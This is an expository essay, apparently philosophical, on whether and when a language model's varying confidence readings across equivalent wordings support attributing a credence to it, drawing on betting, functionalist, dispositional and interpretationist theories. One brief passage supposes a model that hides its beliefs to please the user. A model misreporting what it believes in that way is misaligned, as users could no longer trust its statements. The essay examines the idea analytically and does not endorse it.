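# How Much Confidence Instability Is Compatible with Attributing a Credence to a Language Model

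## Credences, confidence readings and the kinds of variation between them

Large language models, the neural networks behind chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers who study them often attribute credences, or degrees of belief, to them. These attributions matter, for example, when testing whether a model lies, because lying is asserting what one believes to be false, and the test therefore needs some way to find out what the model believes. But a model often gives a different degree of confidence when the same question is worded differently, and researchers have no agreed limit on how much its confidence can vary before it becomes wrong to attribute a credence to it.

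Take the proposition that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper, and suppose that a model gives these replies. The numbers are invented.

| Wording | Reply |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper? | 0.70 |
| What is the probability that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper? | 0.78 |
| Give your confidence, from 0 to 1, that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper. | 0.66 |
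| Consider the statement "The Danube is longer than the Dnieper". How probable is it? | 0.81 |
| Is the Danube longer than the Dnieper? Reply with the probability that it is. | 0.75 |

The five replies average 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The model's credence may be 0.74, with the variation due to noise, or it may be better represented by a range from 0.66 to 0.81. It is also possible that the model has no credence here and merely produced five outputs for five strings of text.

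### Credence, calibration and the next token

Someone who is 80% confident that something is true has a credence of 0.8 in it, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* introduces the term. Credences run from 0 to 1. Titelbaum's *Precise Credences* groups credence with belief, disbelief and certainty, attitudes that most philosophers take to have propositions as their objects. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so an English sentence and its German translation can express the same one. The table looks awkward because the five questions concern a single proposition, and the usual rules of rational credence require equal credence even in two different propositions if they are logically equivalent.

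It is harder to say what it takes to have a credence. The statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's degree of belief in an event as the rate at which that person would bet on it. As Titelbaum recounts, this definition ran into the problem of instability long before language models existed, because nobody could assign a particular credence to people whose betting varied over time. Philosophers now tend to treat betting as one of many things connected to a credence.

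A set of confidence values is well calibrated if the values match the rate of success, so that about 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The common measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, E|P(correct | c) − c|, where c is the confidence. Calibration concerns how confidence relates to the truth across many answers, whereas a credence is someone's attitude to one proposition. A person with a steady credence of 0.95 in each of a hundred falsehoods has credences but is very badly calibrated. Conversely, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated an estimator that returned 0.5 for every question when half of all answers were right. Its calibration error was zero, although it had nothing one could call an opinion on any of the questions.

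A credence also differs from the probability of the next token. If a model gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.74 after the question about the rivers, that number is primarily about what text comes next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that "sure" and "absolutely" would affirm the same proposition, and that it isn't obvious how to count the probability given to tokens such as "probably" and "unsure".

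The probability of an answer's tokens also depends heavily on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets, kept each answer fixed, and computed the probability of its tokens after different prompts. The mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also requested a confidence. The ranking of the answers by score changed as well, so a difference of scale does not explain the result. If token probability were credence, changing the prompt would have raised the models' mean credence in their own answers by 0.58.

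### Four readings, and what temperature does to them

A confidence reading is any number that someone takes from a model as a sign of its credence. The simplest is a percentage the model states when asked, such as "75%". Some researchers ask for a verbal label and convert it to a number. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten labels, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). A token-probability reading uses the probability of "yes" or "true", often divided by the combined probability of the affirmative and negative tokens. An answer frequency is the share of yeses when the model is asked the same question many times, so 74 yeses in 100 trials give 0.74.

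A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, so it can give a reading without any answer from the model. What it measures depends on its training target. Many probes predict whether a statement is true. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained theirs to predict whether the model's own repeated answers would disagree. They compared it with a classifier that used only which words the question contained. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, the probe at the first layer where it became informative did no better than this classifier. A probe's reading may therefore still reflect only the question's wording, even though it comes from the model's activations.

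The readings can differ widely on the same items. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the models' mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their mean token-probability confidence.

Some of the difference, and much of the apparent steadiness, depends on a setting called temperature. For each possible token k the network computes a score x_k. It turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

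p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T),

where T is the temperature, which the user chooses. A low T gives the leading token a larger share and a high T evens the shares out. With only two tokens in play, the formula raises the odds to the power 1/T. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.74 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 it has 0.89, and at T = 2 it has 0.63. At T = 0.1 the model will practically never answer "no". An answer frequency can thus be 0.63 or 0.99 for the same model and the same prompt.

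Temperature also affects stated percentages because, as *ConfTuner* (2025) sets out, the number in "Confidence: 80%" is itself a token with its own probability among the numbers from 0 to 100. If a model gives "75" a probability of 0.40, "80" 0.35 and "70" 0.25, it replies "75" every time as T approaches zero, but its replies vary at T = 1. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a model look more settled without changing anything that could plausibly be its belief. A probe that reads the activations at the end of the prompt is unaffected, since temperature is applied only afterwards. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1, with sampling from the full distribution instead of a truncated one. They add that even then nobody has explained why the distribution of answers should track a credence.

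### Four kinds of variation

Variation between runs of the same prompt comes mainly from this random sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of it, but not all. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts through four models and found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 still shifted from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains one cause. Servers process a request in a batch with other users' requests, and the make-up of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic and hence the rounding.

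When a model reasons before it answers, sampling can change the reasoning as well as the report. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason several times about the same case and sampled several probability reports after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variance in the reports for a case was associated with which stretch of reasoning preceded them. That half is hard to call misreporting, because the model had, in effect, thought the case through differently and reached a different estimate.

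The table at the start is meant to show variation between equivalent wordings. From here on, "spread" means the standard deviation of such readings. Xia and colleagues formalize the matching requirement by calling a confidence method robust if, for any two equivalent prompts, its values for the same answer differ by no more than some tolerance ε. The river readings pass if ε is at least 0.15, but the definition does not fix ε, so it leaves open how much variation is acceptable. Xia and colleagues also score robustness as one minus the average standard deviation. The river example scores just under 0.95, which seems very high even though its readings differ by as much as 0.15.

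With only one reading per wording, we can't separate the variation due to wording from the variation due to sampling. Suppose that repeating any one of the five questions gives readings with a standard deviation of 0.05. Sampling then accounts for 0.0025 of the observed variance of 0.0037, and the wordings contribute a standard deviation of only about 0.03. To measure the effect of wording, we have to either repeat each wording many times or eliminate sampling variation by always taking the most probable token, as Xia and colleagues did.

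A model's confidence can also differ depending on whether it is asked for a percentage, a bet or a decision. Smolin and Wilder built sets of prompts that should all lead to the same choice. One prompt tells the model to act if the probability of an event is above one third. Another penalizes a missed event twice as heavily as a false alarm, and another offers a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not. They ask how to interpret a model that puts an event at 60% but refuses such a bet, which at that probability has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. The model may be incoherent, but risk aversion would produce the same refusal.

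Ghosh and colleagues found a worse mismatch in five small Qwen2.5 models. They compared a percentage, a verbal label, and a choice to answer or pass, where a right answer gained one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between the three were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07, all below the minimum of 0.60 that the team had set beforehand. Under that scoring, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they gave a confidence of 90% or more. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, and Smolin and Wilder found such effects largely absent in the strongest model they examined closely, GPT-5.6 Terra.

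Change after new evidence is different in kind, because a credence should respond to evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) gives the example of wet ground and umbrellas, which suggest rain. News of a water-splashing festival nearby should then lower confidence in rain, and a reading that didn't change would count against the model.

Only variation between equivalent wordings counts as instability in the relevant sense, and it has to be separated from run-to-run variation. When a model's stated percentage disagrees with its bet, there is a further question of whether one state lies behind both. Comparing the two numbers cannot settle this, because attitudes to risk and the scale of the replies also affect the numbers.

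### When is a change of wording irrelevant?

An irrelevant prompt change alters a prompt's wording or format without changing the question's meaning or giving evidence about the proposition. Deciding whether a change meets each of these conditions requires judgment.

Sameness of meaning, at least as people rate it, is a matter of degree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average rating of 76 out of 100 when annotators judged whether pairs of reworded prompts for grading text required the same task. Three language models rated the similarity at 79 to 84%. These ratings are high, but some of the variation between prompts could still reflect real differences in the tasks they specify.

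The condition about evidence is easier to overlook. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, argue that two logically equivalent sentences can still support different conclusions, because a speaker's choice between them can itself be evidence. If people are more likely to use wording A when some fact is true, hearing A raises the probability of that fact. They propose information equivalence as the proper standard, under which two wordings are equivalent only if the choice between them reveals nothing relevant.

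In the river example, someone might ask, "Surely the Danube isn't longer than the Dnieper?" If people phrase the question this doubtfully twice as often when the Danube is the shorter river as when it is the longer one, the phrasing should halve the odds that the Danube is longer. A credence of 0.74, or odds of 2.85 to 1, should then fall to 0.59. This drop of 0.15 would be entirely correct, though it is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest replies in the table.

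This does not justify every such shift. In *FramingQA* (2026), nine open models changed their answers to questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics when the phrasing hinted at the user's own view. The factual information stayed fixed, and a layman's hunch adds little to a full set of facts. A hint can justify a larger shift in a trivia question that comes with no other information. *Hearsay or Fact?* provides a clearer case by comparing "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that". The first presents a fact and the second only testimony, so a smaller shift after the second may be correct. The five river questions were chosen to avoid these complications. None of them hints at an answer, and any difference in what they convey seems too slight to justify a gap of 0.15.

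### Whether there is a credence, and how well one reading measures it

The question "How much spread is too much?" combines two questions that Keeling and Street separate. The first is whether language models have credences at all, which they think is plausible but unproven. The second is whether the available methods track those credences.

If the model has a credence, each reading is that credence plus an effect of the wording plus noise from the run, and the spread indicates how far off a reading is likely to be. With a spread of 0.06, one reading will typically be off by about 0.06, and the average of five by about 0.06/√5, or 0.03, provided the errors from the wordings are independent and not all in the same direction. How much error is tolerable depends on the use, since 0.06 hardly matters for finding out whether the model leans towards the Danube but matters a lot for telling 0.74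 from 0.78.

This arithmetic cannot show that the assumption holds, because any five numbers can be averaged. Before asking how accurate 0.74 is, we need to know what it is supposed to measure. In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott distinguishes saying what a number such as 0.69 represents in a believer from finding that number empirically, through bets or surveys. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin and colleagues test the hypothesis that a model's stated probabilities are its beliefs. They check whether a nearly rational agent with those beliefs could have made the model's choices.

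The size of the spread does not settle whether a model has a credence. A program that prints 0.75 in reply to every question has zero spread but no credence about rivers. A model whose replies range from 0.5 to 0.9 might still have one, if the replies centre on 0.74 for each new batch of wordings, change sensibly when the model is given a map, and match its bets. De Finetti defines a credence as a betting rate, so on his definition whether the rate is steady and whether there is a credence are nearly the same question, because there is nothing beyond the rate to measure. If a credence is instead a state that underlies bets, reports and much else, the readings can vary considerably while the credence stays steady.

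## How much fluctuation theories of credence allow

Theories of credence differ over what makes it true that someone has a credence of 0.74, so they also differ over what an unexplained change in measured confidence would show. None of them yields a numerical limit on fluctuation, such as 0.05 or 0.10. On the strictest accounts, any fluctuation rules out a credence. On the others, whether it does depends on where the fluctuation arises or on what people want to use the attribution for.

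### Bets and preferences

De Finetti's definition almost equates a credence with the bets that reveal it. Frank Ramsey also measured credence through choices, but he expected the measurements to be rough. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), he treats a belief's degree as a causal property of the belief, roughly the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it. He thought cash bets measure this badly because money matters less to people who already have a lot of it, some people like betting and others don't, and the offer of a bet can itself change someone's opinion.

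His own method uses the worth of outcomes instead of money. He first looks for a proposition whose truth a person doesn't care about either way, and on which she is indifferent between winning a prize if it is true and winning the same prize if it is false. She must think it exactly as likely as not. It can therefore serve as a fair coin, and her choices between gambles on it give a scale of how much she values different outcomes. Suppose that she is now indifferent between having B for certain and a gamble that yields A if p is true and C if p is false. Her degree of belief in p is then

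(v(B) − v(C)) / (v(A) − v(C)),

where v is the value she places on each outcome. If A is worth 100 to her, B 74 and C nothing, her degree of belief is 0.74.

Ramsey declined to work out the mathematics in full because, he wrote, it would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result that is valid only to two. The two decimal places are a figure of speech, so they don't set a limit on how much a credence can fluctuate. He thought that we can measure some beliefs more accurately than others, and that different methods would almost certainly give different answers for the same belief. He compared this to the time between two events, which Einstein showed has no single value independent of how we measure it. On this view, an unexplained fluctuation reduces the precision with which we can justifiably state a credence, but it doesn't necessarily mean that there is no credence.

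The statistician Leonard Savage's later theory is much stricter. Savage treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Keeling and Street summarize the main theorem. If a person's preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, then there is exactly one credence function on which the person maximizes expected utility. (The utility function is unique except for its zero point and its unit.)

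Strictly, these axioms allow no fluctuation, because an act does not include the wording of the offer. In the earlier rivers example, suppose a model can choose either a ticket that wins one point if the Danube is longer than the Dnieper or a lottery ticket that wins one point with probability 0.72. When the offer contains the words "how likely", the model acts on a probability of 0.70 and takes the lottery ticket. When the offer contains "what is the probability", it acts on 0.78 and takes the Danube ticket. The two acts are the same both times, so if the choices express strict preferences, the model prefers each ticket to the other, which is impossible in any ordering. Even a gap of 0.001 would violate the axioms, because they also require events fine enough to build a lottery whose probability falls inside the gap.

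If the axioms apply only to preferences at one time, a person who chooses differently on another day may have changed her mind without violating them. This explanation is less plausible for a model, because both prompts go to a network with the same weights, no information carries over between the conversations, and no new evidence about rivers has arrived in between.

A better answer is that choices are not preferences. People's hands slip and their attention wanders, so a stable preference can lie behind variable choices. A common model of noisy choice makes the probability of buying a one-point ticket at price q

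P(buy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c − q)/s)),

where c is the credence and s the amount of noise. Let c be 0.74 and s be 0.03. The agent then buys 94% of the time at a price of 0.66, half the time at 0.74, and 12% of the time at 0.80. With ten times as much noise the figures are 57%, 50% and 45%. It takes many more choices to find the midpoint, but the midpoint is still 0.74. The credence disappears only in the limit, where the agent buys half the time at every price. So the repair replaces a tolerance of zero with a tolerance that has no upper bound.

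Fluctuation theories also fit random variation between runs better than variation between wordings. A model at temperature zero may buy at 0.72 every time after one wording and refuse every time after another, so neither choice is random. We can still call the difference noise if we treat the wordings as a sample from a larger set, but we then have to specify which wordings belong to that set. The credence is the midpoint for the set, and the theory predicts that a new sample of wordings will have the same midpoint.

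Betting accounts face a separate difficulty with language models, which may not care about winning bets. A standard way to elicit honest probabilities from people is to pay them by a rule such as the Brier score. Someone who announces x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If their credence is c, their expected payment is 1 − c(1 − x)² − (1 − c)x², which is highest when they report x = c. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive the payment, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money even if it had a bank account. If it doesn't care, a fluctuating bet may show only that the model had nothing at stake.

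### Causal roles and dispositions

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models are referring to mental states that, together with desires, cause behaviour, rather than to betting behaviour itself. These researchers mostly cite reported percentages and answer frequencies, which would be odd evidence for a pattern of consistent choice. They also hope that credences will explain how a model arrives at its output, and a number derived from the model's choices could not explain that.

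The simplest theory that lets a computer have credences is functionalism, which identifies a mental state with its causal role. Evidence produces and revises a credence, which helps to produce reports, bets and further conclusions. A state in silicon can play that role as well as one in a brain can. A report is only one effect of a credence, and other causes also affect the report. Keeling and Street imagine asking a model a hundred times how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If the most frequent reply is 95% and nearly all replies fall between 93% and 97%, we could plausibly infer a credence of about 95%. They think a human credence similarly disposes a person to report a number near it.

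For a functionalist, it matters where the fluctuation arises. A change of wording may affect only the last step, in which the model turns its estimate into a reported number. The reports are then inaccurate, but their variation, however large, doesn't undermine the credence. Alternatively, the change of wording may alter the state that guides the model's bets and inferences. That state is then responding to something irrelevant to the question, so it fits the role of a credence less well. A little of this is surely tolerable, since human opinions also shift with mood and context. But if the state shifted so much that no estimate carried over from one use to the next, nothing in the model would be playing the role of a credence. Functionalism alone doesn't set a numerical limit on these shifts, although the obvious comparison is with how far the same state moves when the model gets real evidence.

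Finding a steady internal signal that tracks truth wouldn't show that a model has a credence either. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, but Keeling and Street point out that they could do this even if the model had only desires, as long as the strength of those desires happened to correlate with the truth. And even a belief-like state might only mark sentences as true or false, without a degree of confidence such as 0.74.

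Dispositional accounts of belief do not require the hidden state. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert means being disposed to act and react in the ways characteristic of extraverts, whatever goes on in the brain. Similarly, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed, for example, to say so, to refuse to wear them, and to feel revolted at the sight of them. These dispositions hold only if other things are equal, so an exception counts against attributing the belief only if it lacks a good explanation. Someone who keeps quiet because a friend is proud of a new pair still believes that they are hideous. Enough unexplained exceptions produce what Schwitzgebel calls an in-between case, in which attributing the belief is neither quite right nor quite wrong.

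Since his full account includes conscious experience, he introduces "belief*" for systems that may have none. A model believes* P if, among other things, it consistently affirms P when asked, rarely denies it, and draws its obvious consequences. These dispositions must also be relatively stable unless the model meets new evidence against P. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt with their atomic numbers, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought it was probably wrong to attribute a belief* on such a matter to the models of the time, but their answers about the capital of France were stable enough. Models have improved a great deal since, but the examples still illustrate his standard. He doubts that any sharp criterion would work, and recommends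 that the attribution be good enough for the purpose at hand.

His conditions are for belief and need some adjustment before they apply to credence. A model that is almost certain of P should rarely deny it, but a model with a credence of 0.74 has good reason to hedge, and its answers might well vary if it may only answer yes or no. Alternating between "yes" and "no" can therefore match the profile of a middling credence and count against a high one. Giving 0.95 in one conversation and 0.40 in the next, with nothing to explain the difference, would count against a credence of 0.74. How many such lapses make an in-between case is again a matter of judgment.

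### Interpretationism and Dennett's bar codes

Interpretationists hold that an attribution's usefulness for prediction is part of what makes it true. On Lederman and Mahowald's (2024) statement of the view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that even very simple creatures could qualify, and that the view doesn't presuppose consciousness.

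David Lewis, who developed a version of the view in 1974, held that interpretation needs a principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein quote him as saying that we should even ascribe to a subject the errors that we would have made with the same evidence and training. An interpreter of the river replies could say that the model has one credence of about 0.74 and reports it imperfectly, or that its credence changes with each wording. A reasonable subject doesn't change its mind without new evidence, and the model received none, so a charitable interpreter would favour one credence with some reporting errors. But the errors remain unexplained, and the hypothesis explains less as they become larger and more numerous.

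Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change in a question makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its behaviour as the pursuit of one goal. One of the two replies they sketch is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess with you today has no interest in the poetry another wrote for you yesterday. This reply is attractive for chess and poetry, but applied to rewordings it would mean that five different agents answered the five river questions, each with a perfectly steady credence. No spread in the answers could then count against attributing a credence, and we could not use the five attributions to predict the answer to a sixth wording.

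The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always report what it believes. That could explain why a model moves towards an answer that the user seems to want. But the variation that matters here is between answers to questions like "How likely is it?" and "What is the probability?" No hidden motive seems to explain that variation, and a wish to please doesn't, since neither question reveals which answer the user would like.

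Whether a change in confidence counts against attributing a credence also depends on what kind of context produces it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, contrast belief with acceptance, a state in which one treats a proposition as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A lawyer, for example, can accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Philosophers usually tell the two apart by varying the context, because acceptance changes with the practical stakes while belief is supposed to change only with the evidence. A model whose confidence fell whenever mistakes became more serious might therefore have a coherent state, such as acceptance, that isn't a credence. Friedman and Duede argue that existing probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance, so researchers have to observe the model's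 behavior across many contexts.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a useful illustration of how much noise an interpretation can tolerate. It shows six rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six by printing each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which produces five black bars. Dennett calls this pattern "bar code". The program also reversed some of the dots at random, from 1% in the cleanest rectangle to 50% in the noisiest. The bars are obvious at 1%, but at 50% nobody can see them, and the reader has to take Dennett's word that the same program made the rectangle.

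Dennett then asks what makes the pattern real. His answer is that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every dot. A full list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. The alternative is to write "bar code" and list the exceptions. If a share f of the dots are exceptions, the most economical list of them takes about

900 × [−f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)]

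bits, which gives these figures for the amounts of noise that he used:

| Dots reversed | Bits needed for the exceptions | Dots predicted correctly by "bar code" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 99% |
| 10% | 422 | 90% |
| 25% | 730 | 75% |
| 33% | 823 | 67% |
| 50% | 900 | 50% |

At 33% noise the description saves less than a tenth of the bits, but someone using it to bet on single dots at even odds would still do very well. At 50% it is worthless. A functionalist could say that the program is still printing bars underneath the noise, just as a credence might exist behind reports that reveal nothing about it. For Dennett, no pattern is left in the rectangle. His view therefore does set a limit, but on predictive value rather than on spread. Attributing a credence to a model fails when it doesn't help us predict the model's behaviour.

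Well before that point, we may have a choice of patterns, one with a very compact description and a lot of noise, the other with a longer description and less noise. Dennett says that our preference may depend on how quickly and reliably we can detect the simple pattern, how dangerous errors are, and what resources we can spare. For the river replies, "The model's credence is 0.74" is the compact description. "It gives 0.70 after this wording and 0.78 after that one" is longer and more accurate. Suppose the readings are roughly normally distributed around 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.06. If we use the compact description to predict that the next reading will be above 0.5, we will practically always be right. If we predict that it will fall between 0.70 and 0.78, we will be right about half the time. With a standard deviation of 0.12, the success rates are 98% and 26%. Doubling the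 noise therefore matters little if we only want to know which river the model favours, but it roughly halves our success at the narrower prediction.

An average of several readings can be well defined without being useful. Dennett jokes about his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. It is as precise as a centre of gravity, but a centre of gravity helps to predict how things move. A mean of five readings could be like either one. It is useful only if it predicts something, such as readings for new wordings or choices that depend on the rivers, and does so better than rival descriptions such as "the model says about 0.75 whenever it is asked for a probability".

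### How much incoherence is too much

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in language models, and suggest looking inside them. They propose four standards for counting an internal representation as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions we would expect the model to answer correctly. It should be coherent, meaning that it roughly obeys logic or the probability axioms, works for combinations such as "A and B", and gives the same result for paraphrases of a sentence. It should be uniform, so that one decoding method works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. The model should also use it in producing its output, which researchers can test by altering the relevant activations and checking whether the answers get worse in the expected way.

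Coherence is the standard that bears directly on rewording. A measurement of what a model believes should depend on the state of affairs that a sentence describes, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" describes the same one as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein add that coherence lets us see the model as having roughly one view of the world. If it gave very different results for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", we wouldn't know what it really believed. (These two sentences are not quite equivalent, because the second would also be true if the numbers were equal. A slightly higher credence in the second would be correct.)

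Herrmann and Levinstein don't require perfect coherence. All four of their standards come in degrees, and people fall short of them too. A representation has to be coherent enough that talk of belief is fruitful. Their example of a clear failure is extreme. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that identified true sentences with more than 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. They concluded that the probes had found something other than a general representation of truth. This result counts against those probes, but the model might still have had a coherent representation elsewhere.

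One measure of incoherence is how much a bookmaker could win from someone for certain. If the model treats its river readings as fair prices, it will buy a one-point ticket on the Danube for 0.81 after one wording and sell the same ticket for 0.66 after another, losing 0.15 points whichever river is longer. This measures how incoherent the model is, but doesn't settle how much incoherence would rule out a credence. The certain loss also depends on how many wordings the bookmaker tries. For normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 0.06, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is about 0.14 with five wordings and 0.27 with fifty. A cap on the certain loss would therefore be much harder for the same model to meet when tested with more wordings.

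The accuracy standard allows a wide spread. The expected squared error of a reading is the squared error of the average plus the variance. If the Danube is the longer river, an average of 0.74 has a squared error of 0.26² = 0.0676, and a spread of 0.06 adds only 0.0036. Even a spread of 0.20 would add only 0.04, less than the average contributes. So a model could pass an accuracy test with readings that vary far too much to distinguish 0.74 from 0.78.

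The standards work best together. The program that always prints 0.75 is perfectly stable under rewording, but its probabilities for a proposition and its negation add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether stability over time should be a further requirement. They mention the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's suggestion that a belief should generally survive new information, but that concerns changes in evidence, not wording.

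### From token probabilities to credences

The most detailed argument from rewording concerns token probabilities. These attach to pieces of text, while credences attach to propositions, so anyone who wants to infer a model's credence from its token probabilities needs a principle that connects the two. Keeling and Street examine three such bridge principles. Suppose that a model has received the question "Is the Danube longer than the Dnieper?" and that it gives the next token these probabilities, which are invented:

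| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 |
| "yes", "sure", "absolutely" | 0.12 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.20 |
| "probably" | 0.12 |
| "unsure" | 0.08 |
| irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" | 0.08 |

The simple bridge principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", here 0.40. It fails because "sure" affirms the proposition just as well, and there is no reason to ignore its probability.

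The additive principle adds up the probabilities of all affirmative tokens, which gives 0.52. But the model also assigns some probability to tokens that neither affirm nor deny anything. The probabilities of the affirmative and negative tokens add up to only 0.72, so they don't behave like credences in a proposition and its negation, which should add up to 1.

The normalized principle tries to repair this by dividing the affirmative total by the sum of the affirmative and negative totals, which gives 0.52/0.72, or about 0.72. It leaves out "triangle" because that word expresses no attitude to the proposition. But it also leaves out "probably" and "unsure", even though they do express attitudes.

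A more complicated principle could perhaps include hedged answers, but it would have to combine how probable each word is with how much confidence the word expresses. In the example, the result is 0.70 if we count "unsure" as 0.5 and "probably" as 0.7, and 0.73 if we count "probably" as 0.9 instead. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to choose between such values. The choice makes little difference here, but it would matter more for a model that hedged most of its answers.

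Their last objection would apply even if someone solved all this. Rewording the question as "Is it true that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper?" can change the token probabilities without changing the question's meaning. Any principle that takes the credence from the model's response to one prompt therefore has to choose arbitrarily among prompts that mean the same. A principle that avoided this would have to account for equivalent prompts as well as equivalent answers, and they find it unclear what such a principle would be.

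Token probabilities differ across equivalent prompts, so a single credence cannot equal all of them. This counts against the credence itself, and not just its measurement, only if we also assume that a model with a credence would have some privileged token probability equal to it. A functionalist has no reason to assume this, just as someone who thinks that people have opinions need not hold that one way of phrasing a survey question reveals them exactly. Keeling and Street present the objection only as a problem about how we could know a model's credences.

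How much this objection matters for measurement in practice depends on how widely the answers vary. Strictly, it defeats any principle of this kind even if two equivalent prompts give 0.740 and 0.741, but nobody would mind an arbitrary choice between those. In the river example, the choice of prompt can change the result by at most 0.15, and any weighted average of the five readings lies between 0.66 and 0.81. Keeling and Street suggest in a note that one might pool the answers to many equivalent prompts, but they want an independent reason to think that the pooled answers would track a credence. One possible reason is that if a single state contributes to every answer, pooling should cancel wording effects that go in different directions. Whether a single hidden degree of belief does lie behind a model's answers is an empirical question.

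### Credence by definition

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn a principle of this kind into a definition. They take the model's response to one fixed question, "Is it the case that p?", and define

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the total probability of all the ways of assenting and ds(p) that of all the ways of dissenting. Longer replies such as "I couldn't agree more" count as well as single words. With the invented probabilities above, the credence would again be 0.72.

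Hofweber and colleagues answer the problem about "probably" by excluding replies such as "I am quite sure that p" from what fixes a model's credence. Such a reply combines assent to p with a comment on the speaker's own state, and a rational speaker's comments should match its credences. If the comments helped to fix the credence, we couldn't properly ask whether they matched it. Hofweber and colleagues also allow that a model might have a credence of 0.74 in p and 0.40 in its negation. On their view, this counts against the model's rationality but doesn't show that it lacks credences.

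They think that whether these numbers express beliefs at all depends on the purpose of the model's internal states. Belief aims at truth, but the internal states of a model trained only to predict text serve to match its training data, much of which is false or contradictory. They conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs, whereas one further trained to be truthful may well have some. So a model trained only to predict text could answer with perfect steadiness and still believe nothing, while one trained to be truthful could have beliefs despite some incoherence.

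On this definition, fluctuation under other wordings cannot count against attributing a credence to the model. The model's weights determine one distribution of replies to "Is it the case that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper?", and that distribution determines the credence. If the model outputs 0.81 in reply to a different question, that reply does not measure the credence.

Rewording is still a problem for the definition, because the question has to express the proposition in a sentence, and more than one sentence can express it. We could also ask, "Is it the case that the Dnieper is shorter than the Danube?", or ask in German. If one version gives 0.74 and another gives 0.68, the definition assigns two credences to one proposition, which a function can't do. Hofweber and colleagues can't treat this simply as irrationality, as they do with negation, because p and its negation are two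 propositions and can have two values. They could say that the model's credences attach to sentences, but then these would not be credences in the usual sense. They could pick one sentence as the official one, which invites Keeling and Street's objection. Or they could average over sentences, but then they would again have to say how much the sentences may disagree.

Hofweber and colleagues also need to explain why 0.72 is a credence and not merely a ratio of token probabilities. They say that a stronger belief is harder to give up when it conflicts with new evidence or other beliefs. If that is part of what strength of belief means, the number has to be connected to what the model does elsewhere, including when the question is worded differently. A model could have a definite ratio after their fixed question without any such connections, and it would then be hard to say why the ratio counts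 as a credence.

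## What reliability standards from psychological testing require

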